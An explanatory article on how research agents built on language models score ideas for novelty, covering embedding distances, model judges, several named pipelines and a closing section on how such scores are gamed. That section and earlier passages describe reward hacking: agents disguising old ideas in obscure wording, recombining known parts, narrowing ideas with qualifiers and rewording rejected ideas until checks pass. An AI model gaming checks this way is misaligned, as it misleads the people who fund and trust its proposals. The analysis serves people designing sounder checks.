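# Rewarding novelty of ideas in language-model research agents

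## What novelty means and how research ideas are scored for it

A research agent is a system built on a language model that carries out some or all of the steps of research, from proposing ideas to writing papers. Proposing an idea takes such a system much less time and money than testing one. Suppose a hospital asks an agent for ways to make its X-ray software more accurate. The agent can write 300 proposals overnight. Testing one of them means writing code, training a model for several days and comparing the result with the old software. The hospital can pay for only five tests, so it needs a way to choose which proposals to test.

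In real projects, too, few ideas succeed. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), whose agent starts from a published paper and tries to improve on it, reports that about ten ideas were evaluated and one worked. It also cites another team's count, in which 21 of roughly 5,000 unique ideas led to genuine innovations, or about one in 240. *AIM* (2026), a paper on how agents should manage their stock of ideas, argues that getting reliable evidence about an idea takes the most resources, since both implementation and checking are resource-intensive. Meanwhile, the machine labour available to produce more ideas is growing. According to internal OpenAI figures in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026.

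Designers therefore put a selection step between proposing and testing ideas, and it usually assesses novelty among other qualities. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 17 research pipelines and found that those with an idea-generation stage almost always check the ideas for novelty. The result of this check determines which ideas get computing time and human attention.

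### Novelty and its neighbours

An idea is novel to the extent that prior work, meaning the papers or other records it is compared against, does not already contain it. Novelty therefore depends on both the idea and the records chosen for comparison. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) derives three rules for any sensible score from this point. The score should fall when the comparison papers cover more of the idea, rise when they become less relevant to it, and fall when they come from a later period.

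The choice of records strongly affects which ideas count as new. One of the hospital's 300 proposals might be new to radiology but ten years old in satellite image analysis. Whether the check counts it as new depends on whether the database includes remote sensing, which the designer decided before the agent wrote any proposals.

A radiologist who has never met the satellite technique will find the proposal surprising, but that surprise depends on what the radiologist already knows. Perplexity, the standard measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, likewise depends on the model. It is higher when the model predicts the words less well, and some researchers have used it as a sign of originality. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the introductions of 513 accepted and 513 rejected submissions to a machine-learning conference, grouped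 by their soundness and presentation scores so that the remaining difference would lie mostly in the ideas. Average perplexity was 8.62 for accepted papers and 8.50 for rejected ones, with a spread of about 1.6 in each group, so it hardly separates them. Acceptance is only a rough stand-in for novelty, but the result is consistent with perplexity being designed to measure fluency.

Diversity is how much the ideas in a batch differ from one another. *MindFlow* (2026), a system for generating research ideas, measures novelty as an idea's distance from the existing literature and diversity as one minus the average similarity between pairs of ideas in the batch. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) also separates the two, but measures diversity as the proportion of ideas in the batch that are unique. If 40 of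 the hospital's 300 proposals are versions of a single new idea, all 40 may score well on novelty, and selecting on novelty alone could use all five tests on that one idea.

That leaves feasibility and value. Feasibility is how likely it is that the proposed work can be carried out with available methods, data and effort. Value is whether the result would be worth having if the work succeeded. (A survey of the field, by Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, uses a broader term, "valueness", which takes in correctness, plausibility, feasibility and usefulness together.) Two of the agent's proposals will show why novelty needs both beside it:

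- Sort the training X-rays by the weekday on which the hospital took them, and show the model all the Mondays first. Quite possibly nobody has published this. It is also easy to do, and there is no reason to think it would help.
- Stop training when accuracy on a held-out set of pictures begins to fall. This often helps, and it has been textbook advice for decades.

A good novelty score correctly ranks the weekday proposal above the textbook one, but novelty is only one of several things the hospital needs to know about a proposal.

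Human reviewers also have trouble separating novelty from quality. In 2022 and 2023 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, asked its reviewers to rate the technical and empirical novelty of each paper. From the papers on which reviewers agreed, Liu and Zhai took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated on each scale. Whether a paper was in the high or low group matched whether the conference accepted it for 93.5% of papers on technical novelty and 97% on empirical novelty. The match would be weaker among ordinary papers, and the form invited some confusion because each scale combined "novelty and significance" in a single number. Still, these are the most direct human ratings of novelty available in bulk, and a novelty score that agrees with them may be reflecting quality.

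### Filter, ranking and reward

The usual reason for scoring novelty, even when the goal is value, is that agents left alone stay close to what is already known. An agent chosen or trained only for experiments that succeed would do well by proposing small changes to methods that already work. Shahhosseini and colleagues describe two technical causes of the same tendency. Agents that first read related papers tend to produce ideas near well-represented clusters of existing work, and a common method of training models on human preferences favours "safe" answers. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) gathered 219,655 usable ideas from five agent set-ups working from the same sets of published papers, and concluded that the agents narrow exploration. *rTaste* (2026), a benchmark of early research judgment, also reports that agents' ideas stay close to their source literature,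 citing work by Tang and Yang.

A designer can use a novelty score against this tendency in three ways. As a filter, the score rejects ideas below some threshold before anyone spends money on them; an automated step that searches prior work and passes or rejects an idea in this way is a novelty check. As a ranking, the score puts the candidates in order and the agent goes on with the best. The agent in *OmniScientist* (2026), for instance, drafts at least five ideas, assesses the novelty risk and feasibility of each, and keeps the strongest. As a reward, the score becomes a training signal, and the model changes so as to obtain more of it. (Some pipelines only show the score to the agent as advice, which is weaker than any of these.)

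Errors in the score affect the three uses to very different degrees. Suppose, for illustration, that real differences in novelty account for half the variance in the scores of the 300 proposals and error accounts for the other half, with both normally distributed. A filter that passes the better-scoring half selects ideas that score on average 0.8 standard deviations above the batch mean, and half of that lead, 0.4, is error. A ranking that keeps only the top five selects ideas that score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, of which about 1.2 is error. Stricter selection therefore favors overestimated ideas more strongly, and the problem grows with the number of candidates if the number kept stays the same.

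With training, the batch of ideas is no longer fixed, because after each round the model becomes more likely to write whatever scored well, whether the score reflected real novelty or an overestimate. If odd vocabulary slightly raises the score, a filter will occasionally pass an oddly worded proposal, but a model trained on the same score can learn to write that way every time. This is gaming, which here means raising a novelty score without making the idea newer in substance, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Shahhosseini and colleagues call it reward hacking and list it among the known hazards of training idea generators by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

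These uses overlap somewhat. A filter that sends rejected ideas back to the agent until one passes works a bit like a reward, even though the model's parameters never change. Good performance as a one-off filter is therefore not enough evidence that a score will be reliable in such a loop, and it is even weaker evidence that the score will be reliable in training.

### The tools

Automated scoring generally begins with retrieval, a search of a database for the papers most relevant to the idea. A program then estimates how close each paper is to the idea, commonly by either computing a distance or asking a language model.

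The distance approach relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. For the two-number lists (4, 3) and (3, 4), the products add up to 24 and both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

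The simplest novelty score for an idea $x$, given retrieved papers $p_1, \dots, p_n$, is one minus the highest of these similarities:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = 1 - \max_i \cos(x, p_i)$$

Suppose that retrieval finds five papers for one of the X-ray proposals, with similarities 0.82, 0.64, 0.58, 0.51 and 0.45. The score is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, which is low, and the other four papers don't affect it. The score uses the maximum because one close precedent is enough to make an idea old, however little the idea resembles other work. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated ideas, also counts the other papers. It takes a weighted average of the highest similarity and the mean similarity, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and converts the result into a novelty score. In the example, the mean is 0.60 and the weighted average is 0.73.

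The score also depends heavily on retrieval. In this example, if the search misses the closest paper, the score doubles to 0.36 even though the idea is no newer.

In *Identify novel elements of knowledge with word embedding*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023) computed the distance from a paper to its nearest predecessor, along with several related distances, using embeddings trained on 23 million scientific publications. They then surveyed scientists about their own recent papers and got 825 responses. The distances rose with one kind of novelty, the discovery of new phenomena, substances or molecules. They showed little relation to new explanations and a weak negative relation to new methods, materials and data. This is a problem for scoring the ideas of research agents, because many of these agents work in machine learning, where a new idea is very often a new method. The embeddings simply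 averaged over the words in a title and abstract, so a newer embedding model might do better, though this shouldn't be assumed.

Liu and Zhai tested the nearest-paper score more directly by changing the comparison papers and checking whether the score moved the right way. Adding an exact copy of the paper under test lowered the score every time, and adding a paraphrase lowered it 99% of the time. When they reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and scattered them across different papers, the score fell only 66% of the time. They also collected 197 real cases in which an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding the named work lowered the score in just 25% of these cases. In the rest, the score stayed the same because another paper was already closer. The named work typically ranked about eighth in similarity, which suggests that the earlier work an expert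 sees as undermining a paper's novelty is often not the most similar text.

An idea's distance from existing papers also depends on how crowded its field is, so a routine idea in a sparse field can look more isolated than a novel idea in a crowded one. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, correct for this by comparing an idea with its own neighbourhood. They calculate the idea's average distance to its 50 nearest papers, then do the same for each of its 100 nearest papers. The idea's score is the percentage of those 100 papers whose average distance is no greater than its own. On a test that mixed computer science with medicine, the method ranked a novel paper above a non-novel one about 80% of the time, against about 60% for rival methods. However, the papers labelled "novel" were recent and those labelled "non-novel" were older and highly cited,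 so a score that only detected recent topics would also have done well.

The alternative to a distance is a novelty judge, a language model that rates or compares ideas for novelty, with or without retrieved papers. Its instructions usually include a scale. In the scale from *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* (2025), 0.0 means a copy or rewording of an existing idea, 0.3 a strict subset of one, 0.5 an overlap of about half, 0.7 minor similarities, and 1.0 a distinct direction. A single distance cannot distinguish a subset from a half-overlap, and in principle a judge can also recognise the same idea in different words.

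Judges are inconsistent in practice. When Lu and colleagues ran the same judge on the same item three times, consistency was only 40%. Wang and colleagues warn that a judge may give contradictory ratings to the same idea phrased two ways. A distance, by contrast, is the same each time it is computed on the same text and database.

A judge's ratings may also not depend on the papers it receives. Liu and Zhai tested RAG-Novelty, a judge that retrieves similar papers before rating a paper's novelty. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with ICLR reviewers' ratings of technical novelty, while no other system they tried exceeded 0.18. But the correlation stayed at 0.68 when they gave the judge the retrieval summary of a random other paper, and it vanished among accepted papers alone. The judge was apparently rating how good the title and abstract looked. When Liu and Zhai added an exact copy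 of the paper to the comparison papers, the paper's novelty rating fell only 28% of the time.

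## How research agents check whether an idea is new

Designers combine searches, distances and judges in different ways. For each pipeline in their survey, Liu and colleagues recorded where it judges novelty, what text it judges, which papers it uses, and what happens to an idea that does badly. The pipelines differ most on the last point. The AI Scientist discards the idea, CoI-Agent writes a replacement, and ResearchAgent gives it a low mark and keeps revising. In AI-Researcher, a model with its search tools switched off picks the most novel of five ideas, and the program drops the other four without saving a score. Agent Laboratory doesn't check novelty before its experiments. A model reviewer marks the finished paper for originality, but only after the computing budget has been used.

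Nearly all of these checks return one verdict for a whole idea, but most proposals make several claims. Liu and colleagues' extraction program found an average of about two and a half per proposal. If one of the hospital's proposals combines a new way of labelling X-rays with a standard way of training on them, a single verdict can't record that only the labelling is new. Liu and colleagues therefore propose ClaimNov, a method that compares each claim separately.

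### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with several universities, takes a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) described the first version in *The AI Scientist*. It starts from a template, a small working program that a person supplies. A model proposes changes to the template and rates each idea for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. A separate check then filters out ideas that are not new enough.

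The supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the same system, prints the instructions for this check in full. The check runs as follows:

1. The program gives the model the idea, a description of the task and the template code, with an instruction to be "a harsh critic for novelty".
2. The model reasons about the idea in writing and composes a search query.
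3. The program sends the query to Semantic Scholar, a database of scholarly papers, and returns the top ten results with their abstracts.
4. The model either writes another query or announces its verdict in a fixed phrase, "Decision made: novel" or "Decision made: not novel". It has at most ten rounds.
5. The program looks for the phrase in the model's answer and discards the idea if the verdict is "not novel".

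The model should reject an idea if it finds a paper that "significantly overlaps" with it, but it must decide for itself what counts as significant. It sees at most 100 abstracts, all retrieved by its own queries. According to the instructions, a query works best when the model can recall the exact title or author names of the paper it is looking for. This advice is of little use when the model doesn't already know the earlier work.

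Suppose the hospital's agent proposes the technique that is ten years old in satellite image analysis. If every query contains "X-ray" or "radiology", the results will probably include nothing about satellites, and the model can accurately report that it found no overlap. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to keyword search. It also cites an independent evaluation in which the system accepted micro-batching, the well-established technique of splitting each batch of training examples into smaller pieces, as a novel idea. Micro-batching doesn't come from an obscure field, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't be the only cause of these errors.

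Published accounts differ on what happens when ten rounds pass without a decision. Shahid and colleagues say the system automatically counts the idea as novel, while Liu and colleagues say the check as released rejects it. The printed instructions don't settle the matter, but Liu and colleagues are probably right, because they adapted the check and ran it on hundreds of proposals. Passing undecided ideas could send a proposal too vague to search for straight to the experiments, but rejecting them may discard a good idea that the model finds hard to classify.

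*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the template and moved the literature search into the stage where the model writes the idea. At each step the model can either search Semantic Scholar or finalise its proposal, and it is instructed to search at least once before finalising. The finished proposal includes a passage on related work. Yamada and colleagues argue that this grounds ideas in the literature from the outset, and it may well do so, since the model can change direction before it has settled on a plan.

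The new arrangement has no equivalent of "Decision made: not novel". After each search, the model revises its proposal under an instruction to keep to the spirit of the original idea unless it has "glaring issues". Liu and colleagues found no output that a program could use to reject an idea. The search results end up as prose in the related-work passage, and a person chooses which idea to run. They also note that the search sorts results by citations. A recent paper with few citations could therefore miss the top ten even if it contains the same idea.

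Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) published a version of the later paper in *Nature* under the same title. It presents the two systems as two modes of The AI Scientist. The template-based mode keeps the ten-round check, and the template-free mode keeps the search built into idea writing. The paper became widely known because one of the system's manuscripts scored above the average acceptance threshold at an ICLR conference workshop. That manuscript came from the template-free mode, which has no separate novelty verdict. The team filtered the outputs by hand at each stage and chose three manuscripts to submit. Its stated criteria were fit with the workshop's topic, code that correctly implemented the idea, and correct formatting. Novelty was not a criterion, so the workshop result is not evidence that the automated check works.

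### The pipeline of Si, Yang and Hashimoto

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, built an agent to compare its ideas with those of human researchers. All the ideas concern ways of prompting language models and fall under seven topics, including factuality, coding and safety. The agent generates thousands of ideas, on the theory that a few will be good.

For each topic, the agent gathers up to 120 papers from Semantic Scholar, and a model scores them for relevance and interest. The model then writes 4,000 short "seed" ideas. Each prompt includes ten papers drawn at random from the best-scoring ones, six worked examples, and the titles of the model's earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat those ideas.

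The agent still repeats some of its earlier ideas. The program turns every seed idea into an embedding and treats two ideas as duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.8, a threshold that Si and colleagues chose after looking at pairs by hand. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) remain. This step keeps the ideas diverse, but it compares them only with one another, so an idea published years ago passes if the agent has proposed it only once.

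The remaining proposals then enter a Swiss-system tournament, a format used in chess. In each round, the program pairs proposals with similar scores, and a model picks the better one, which gains a point. After five rounds, each proposal has between zero and five points. With 200 proposals, this takes 500 comparisons instead of the 19,900 needed to compare every pair, and about six proposals finish with five points.

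Si and colleagues tested the model that ranks ideas on 1,200 ICLR submissions about language models, rewritten as project proposals. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it identified the accepted one 71.4% of the time (chance is 50%). When it ranked all the submissions in a five-round tournament, the top ten had an average review score of 6.42 and the bottom ten 4.69. The researchers chose five rounds because that gave the widest gap, 1.73 points against 1.30 with six rounds, so the result probably overstates the ranker's ability somewhat. The ranker also often disagreed with human judgment, as only 17 of the 49 ideas that one of the researchers picked by hand from the same pool matched its selection.

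The tournament predicts acceptance at a conference, and Liu and colleagues note that its criteria do not include novelty. A separate filter compares each proposal with prior work. A model writes keyword queries for the proposal, and the program retrieves ten abstracts. For each paper in turn, the model then answers whether it addresses the same problem with the same approach. If any answer is "yes", the program rejects the proposal and keeps the matching paper as evidence.

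When Liu and colleagues tested the judge, it was far stricter than the wording of this rule suggests. The rule rejects a proposal only if a single earlier paper matches both its problem and its approach, so a proposal that takes its problem from one paper and its method from another should pass. A rule's wording is a poor guide to how often a model will reject proposals, which is one reason to test these checks instead of just reading their instructions.

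### Rewriting, rating and ranking

CoI-Agent (CoI stands for "chain of ideas") revises an idea when its novelty check rejects it. In the check Liu and colleagues describe, a model writes up to three search queries, and each returns up to five papers, so the judge compares the whole idea with at most 15 titles and abstracts. The judge rejects an idea only if the overlap is close to plagiarism. If it finds a match, it names and summarises the paper, and the program passes both the name and the summary to the model that writes the ideas, which then produces a new version. There is no limit on the number of attempts. Each check costs little compared with an experiment. With a 2026 model as judge, the final call cost about four cents and took 19 seconds.

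The feedback in this loop identifies the paper that the idea writer must avoid resembling. The writer may then produce a different idea, or it may reword the same idea so that it no longer resembles that paper. Liu and colleagues ran only a small pilot on such loops and did not establish how repeated rejection affects the final ideas. CoI-Agent also passes an idea when the search finds nothing. A search can return nothing because the idea is new or because the query used words that nobody else uses, and this rule does not distinguish between the two.

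SciMON, another system in the survey, retrieves the 20 most similar idea sentences from its training data, and a model rewrites the idea until its similarity to them falls below a threshold.

The Idea Novelty Checker of Shahid and colleagues breaks an idea into its purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application. It searches for papers using both keywords and the full text of the idea, keeps the 100 whose embeddings are most similar to the idea's, and uses a model to narrow these to ten by comparing facets. An idea counts as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in at least one of purpose, mechanism and evaluation, combines facets in a new way, or applies them in a new field. If an idea is rejected, the program can suggest a different facet and regenerate the idea. A person can also overrule the verdict.

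This definition gives the judge a much clearer question than "significant overlap", but it is generous. The textbook proposal to stop training when held-out accuracy falls would count as novel if the hospital validated it in a way that none of the ten papers had used. The definition came out of a study in which two of the researchers rated 51 ideas by hand. They often found that the closest papers were not enough to judge novelty, so they also drew on their knowledge of the field. In a second round they used only the supplied papers and two categories, novel and not novel. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.68. The restriction made the ratings more uniform, but it also removed the wider knowledge that might have shown an idea to be old.

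ResearchAgent uses its novelty review to revise ideas, not to reject them. It writes a problem, a method and an experiment design, and puts each through three rounds of review and revision. A model reviewer rates originality from 1 to 5 and adds comments, which guide the next revision. The system keeps the best-scoring version, even if its originality rating is low. Liu and colleagues point out that the reviewer makes no new search. It works from the papers that the system collected before writing the idea, and it receives the references without their abstracts. It can identify earlier work outside that collection only if the model recalls it.

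Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses for working scientists, ranks them in a tournament and reviews their novelty in two stages. According to Liu and colleagues, a quick initial review relies on the model's existing knowledge and discards hypotheses that seem old. The rest get a full review, which searches the web or a collection supplied by the scientist and summarises the known work for comparison. The scientist can also state whether novelty is needed at all, which is sensible because a hospital may only need a method that works, even if it is old. The drawback is that if the initial review mistakes a new idea for an old one, the system discards it before a literature search could correct the error.

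Robin, a system for biological discovery, shows how a ranking can include novelty without a separate check. It first writes a literature report of 800 to 1,500 words on each candidate. A model then compares candidates in pairs on five criteria, one of which is novelty, and the program converts the results into strengths with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, a candidate with strength $s_i$ beats one with strength $s_j$ with probability

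$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A candidate with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Robin discards no candidates, and people choose from the ranked list what to test in the laboratory. If all 300 of the hospital's proposals were old, a tournament would still rank one of them first, and its strength would not show that it was old.

AutoResearchClaw checks novelty by comparing keywords, without a model as judge. It runs up to five searches across three databases, with 15 results each, and adds the papers it found at an earlier stage. It then computes the Jaccard similarity between the keywords of the hypotheses and those of each paper, which is the number of shared keywords divided by the number of distinct keywords in both lists combined. If the hypotheses have eight keywords, the paper has ten, and three appear in both, the similarity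 is 3/15, or 0.2. The program then recommends whether to proceed, differentiate or abort. A person receives the recommendation as advice, and the pipeline doesn't stop for it.

This keyword check is fast and free, but it cannot recognise synonyms. A hypothesis about "radiographs from several sites" shares no keywords with a paper on "X-rays across hospitals", so their similarity is zero even if both describe the same experiment.

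### Measuring density

The percentile method of Wang and colleagues, called Relative Neighbor Density, also does without a judge, but it compares meanings through embeddings. Its database holds about 28 million abstracts from PubMed, which covers biomedicine, and arXiv, which is strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science. Written out, the average distance from an idea $x$ to its 50 nearest papers $p_1, \dots, p_{50}$ is

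$$D(x) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50} \bigl(1 - \cos(x, p_k)\bigr)$$

A large $D$ means that the surroundings are sparse. The idea's percentile among its 100 nearest papers is then

$$\text{score}(x) = 100 \times \frac{\#\{\,j \le 100 : D(p_j) \le D(x)\,\}}{100}$$

Suppose a radiology idea has $D = 0.30$, and 85 of its 100 nearest papers have values of 0.30 or less, so it scores 85. An idea in a thinly studied field has $D = 0.45$, but only 40 of its 100 nearest papers have values of 0.45 or less, so it scores 40. Raw distance would rank the second idea as more novel, but the percentile ranks it lower because a distance of 0.45 is not unusual in its field.

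Wang and colleagues tested whether the second step helps. On machine-learning papers alone, the raw average distance ranked a novel paper above a non-novel one 85% of the time, compared with 82% for the percentile. When they mixed machine-learning and medical papers, the raw distance fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing, while the percentile stayed at 80%. An agent that works in a single field may therefore gain little from the second step.

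They also compared the percentile with a judge that read the ten nearest papers and looked for substantial overlap, much like the check in The AI Scientist. Using Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, the judge scored 81% on machine learning, about the same as the percentile. On medicine, the judge scored 62% and the percentile 77%. A Swiss-system tournament using the same model without retrieved papers scored about 50% in both fields. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test papers are easier to tell apart than the borderline cases scientists face.

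Because $D$ averages over 50 papers, a single exact predecessor barely changes it. This test could hardly reveal that weakness. If an idea's 50 nearest papers all lie at a distance of 0.40 and someone adds a copy of the idea to the database, the average falls only to 0.392. An idea that one obscure paper has already published in full can therefore keep a high score, whereas the simpler score based on the nearest paper would drop to zero. The method measures how heavily people have worked in an area, which is useful, but a novelty check also has to detect a single earlier paper with the same idea.

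The score is somewhat noisy, too. With 100 neighbours, the standard error near the middle of the scale is about five points if the neighbours' values are independent, so a difference between 52 and 56 means little. The score also doesn't come with a paper that a person could read to see why an idea scored badly. Wang and colleagues suggest using the score as a reward for training models to produce novel ideas, but a model could game it by placing its ideas in sparse regions, whether or not the ideas were new.

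The table sets the designs side by side.

| System | What it compares | With what | After a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, template-based | Whole idea | Up to 100 abstracts from the model's own searches | The program discards the idea |
| The AI Scientist, template-free | Whole idea, during writing | Search results, ten at a time | The model may revise; there is no verdict |
| Si and colleagues | Whole proposal, against one paper at a time | Ten retrieved abstracts | The program discards it and keeps the matching paper |
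| CoI-Agent | Whole idea | Up to 15 titles and abstracts | The model writes a new version, without limit |
| Idea Novelty Checker | Facets of the idea | Ten papers chosen in two stages | The program suggests another facet and generates again |
| ResearchAgent | Problem, method and experiment, each separately | Papers collected before writing | The model revises; nothing is discarded |
| Co-Scientist | Whole hypothesis | The model's memory, then the web or a supplied collection | The initial review discards it |
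| Robin | Pairs of candidates | A literature report on each | The candidate ranks lower |
| AutoResearchClaw | Keywords | Titles and abstracts from three databases | A person receives a recommendation |
| Relative Neighbor Density | Whole idea, as an embedding | About 28 million abstracts | None specified; it returns only a score |

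## How a novelty score can be gamed

An old idea can get past most of these checks through obscure framing, which means describing known work in unfamiliar words or from an unfamiliar starting point, so that its source is hard to find or recognise. For example, textbooks advise stopping training when accuracy on held-out pictures begins to fall. The hospital's agent might describe this same method as "a homeostatic limit on exposure, reached when a network's gains on familiar radiographs no longer carry over to new ones". The proposal would then contain almost none of the words people normally use for the method.

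### Hiding the source

A check based on a literature search must succeed at two steps to catch such a proposal. The search has to find the source, which happens with probability $r$. The judge then has to recognise the source as the same idea, with probability $c$. The check therefore catches the proposal with probability

$$P(\text{caught}) = r \times c$$

Suppose the search returns the source of a disguised idea with probability $r = 0.6$, and the judge recognises a returned source with probability $c = 0.9$. The check then catches 54% of disguised ideas and passes the other 46%. A flawless judge would raise the catch rate only to 60%, because it can't recognise a paper that the search didn't return. A search that found 90% of sources would raise the catch rate to 81%, even with the original judge.

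Both probabilities are probably well below 1 in practice. Liu and colleagues took 837 generated ideas that a model had matched to an existing paper, in collections of up to 400 papers. When their search returned ten papers per claim, it found the matching paper for 57% of the ideas, and with 40 per claim it found 82%. Real databases hold millions of papers. As for recognition, *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) gave judges the related papers along with each idea, so the search could not fail. The judges still tended to look for some novelty where there was none, and no model correctly placed an idea in the lowest category. (Tests with disguised papers measure the catch rate more directly.)

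A novelty check is much weaker if the agent can reword a rejected idea and resubmit it, because the check then has to catch every version. For example, if a check catches each version 54% of the time and the attempts are independent, it catches all of three versions about 16% of the time (0.54³). At least one version gets through the other 84% of the time.

Suppose that 40 of 100 proposals are old and that the check never rejects a new one. If each proposal gets one attempt, about 18 old ones pass and make up 23% of all the proposals that pass. With three attempts, about 34 old ones pass and their share is 36%, only slightly below the 40% expected with no check. To let through only 5% of old proposals in three attempts, the check would need to catch over 98% of them on each attempt.

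Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a source may be missing from the database, and rewording the idea doesn't change that. If the search always finds 60% of sources and never finds the other 40%, while the check's ability to recognize a match varies with the wording, an old idea gets through within three attempts only 56% of the time. Feedback, by contrast, could let more old ideas through. CoI-Agent's idea writer learns which paper matched, so later versions may be harder to catch than the first. If the catch rate fell from 54% to 40% and then to 30%, about 94% of old ideas would get through within three attempts. Liu and colleagues' pilot doesn't show which effect is larger, because CoI-Agent's check rejected only one of the 40 starting ideas and ClaimNov rejected three, which left almost nothing to rewrite.

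An unfamiliar framing may also raise a judge's rating even when no earlier work matches the idea. *HindSight* (2026) compared judges' ratings with research published later and concluded that judges reward "novelty of framing" over the anticipation of real impact.

### Combining known parts

Superficial recombination, which joins known parts of different works without new insight, can game a novelty score without any disguise. Suppose paper A describes a way to remove clouds from satellite pictures and paper B describes a way to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. A proposal to use A's method for B's task takes everything from these two papers, but it should pass a rule like Si and colleagues', which checks for a full match in a single paper.

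The score based on the nearest paper has the same weakness, which a simplified case makes visible. Suppose that the embeddings of $k$ source papers are at right angles to one another and that the proposal's embedding is an equal mixture of them. Its cosine similarity to each source is $1/\sqrt{k}$, so

$$\text{novelty} = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

A copy of one paper scores 0, a mixture of two unrelated papers scores 0.29, and a mixture of four scores 0.50. The gain is smaller for papers in the same field because they are more alike. For example, a mixture of two papers with a similarity of 0.6 scores only 0.11. An agent can still raise the score by mixing in material from more existing papers.

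Liu and Zhai also ran their scattered-claims test on other systems. The judge from The AI Scientist lowered its score in 70% of cases when they added an exact copy of a paper to the comparison papers, but it did no better than chance when they scattered the paper's claims across several papers. NovaScore, which splits a text into small units and compares each one separately, changed its score by the same amount whether the claims were scattered or all in one paper. However, it lowered its score for exact copies only 73% of the time. Comparing smaller units therefore helps detect recombination, at least in principle, but NovaScore was less reliable than the nearest-paper score at detecting plain copying.

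An agent can usually pass a novelty check by pairing known methods with known tasks at random, because many combinations are untried. A thousand methods and a thousand tasks give a million pairs. Even if a field has published 50,000 papers, each on a different pair, 95% of the pairs are still untried. A check that made no errors would therefore pass 95% of randomly chosen pairs, although there is no reason to expect a useful result from most of them.

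Penalising recombination would also penalise good science, much of which recombines known parts. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) linked unusual combinations of cited work to scientific impact. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites a later study, by Shi and Evans (2023), that associates surprising combinations of contents and contexts with impact. Liu and Zhai also argue that assembling known claims into a coherent whole is itself a contribution. A penalty would affect research agents especially heavily. Shahhosseini and colleagues use a scheme from Margaret Boden, a theorist of creativity, which has three kinds of creativity: combining existing concepts, exploring a space of ideas, and transforming that space. They find that current systems tend to stay with the first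 two.

This is a good argument against a blanket penalty, but a weaker one for passing every combination an agent proposes, because the evidence on impact comes from published papers. Scientists had chosen the combinations in those papers for a reason, and most of the papers had passed review. Suppose one in a thousand of the 950,000 untried pairs is worth testing. A blanket penalty would reject the 950 good ones, while a check with no penalty would pass 999 poor pairs for each good one.

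A proposal that combines existing ideas needs a good reason for combining them. A pacemaker hides lung tissue in an X-ray much as a cloud hides the ground from a satellite, so a method for reconstructing what lies behind clouds might help with patients who have pacemakers. That proposal rests on a specific similarity, and a test could show it to be wrong. "Apply cloud removal to pneumonia detection" has no such basis. But a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any pair of ideas, so a judge that reads only the proposals may not be able to tell which ones have a sound basis.

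The novelty rubric in *NanoResearch* (2026), a system for automating research, uses a scale of 1 to 10. A recombination of known components gets 5 or 6, a substantively different mechanism gets 7 or 8, and 9 or 10 requires a core idea beyond routine recombination. This seems sensible, since it neither rejects a combination outright nor gives it full marks. But an agent trying to raise its score has a reason to present a combination as a new mechanism.

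### Narrowing and drifting

An agent can also add qualifiers to an old idea, without changing the method, until no paper matches it. Suppose 5,000 papers describe training a model on contrast-adjusted X-rays, and each qualifier in a proposal applies to one in five of the papers that remain. The agent restricts the idea to children, then to portable machines, then to small hospitals, and so on. The expected number of matching papers falls from 5,000 to 1,000, 200, 40, 8 and 1.6. After a sixth qualifier, it is 0.32, and if matches occur at random, the chance that no paper matches is about 73%.

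How well this works depends on how the check defines novelty. The scale quoted earlier gives 0.3 to a strict subset of an existing idea, so a narrowed proposal should get a low score. The *NanoResearch* rubric likewise focuses the judge on the core mechanism and penalises trivial changes, such as different training settings. By contrast, the Idea Novelty Checker counts a new field of application as novel, so adding a single qualifier may be enough to pass.

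Some qualifiers do matter. A model trained on adults may fail on children, whose bones look different, and finding out could be worth more to the hospital than a new method. A useful check would have to ask whether a restriction changes what people expect to happen. Portable machines produce poorer pictures, so restricting the study to them might change the expected result. Restricting it to X-rays taken on Mondays probably wouldn't. (Comparisons of judges with experts offer some evidence on whether models' questions are in fact too narrow.)

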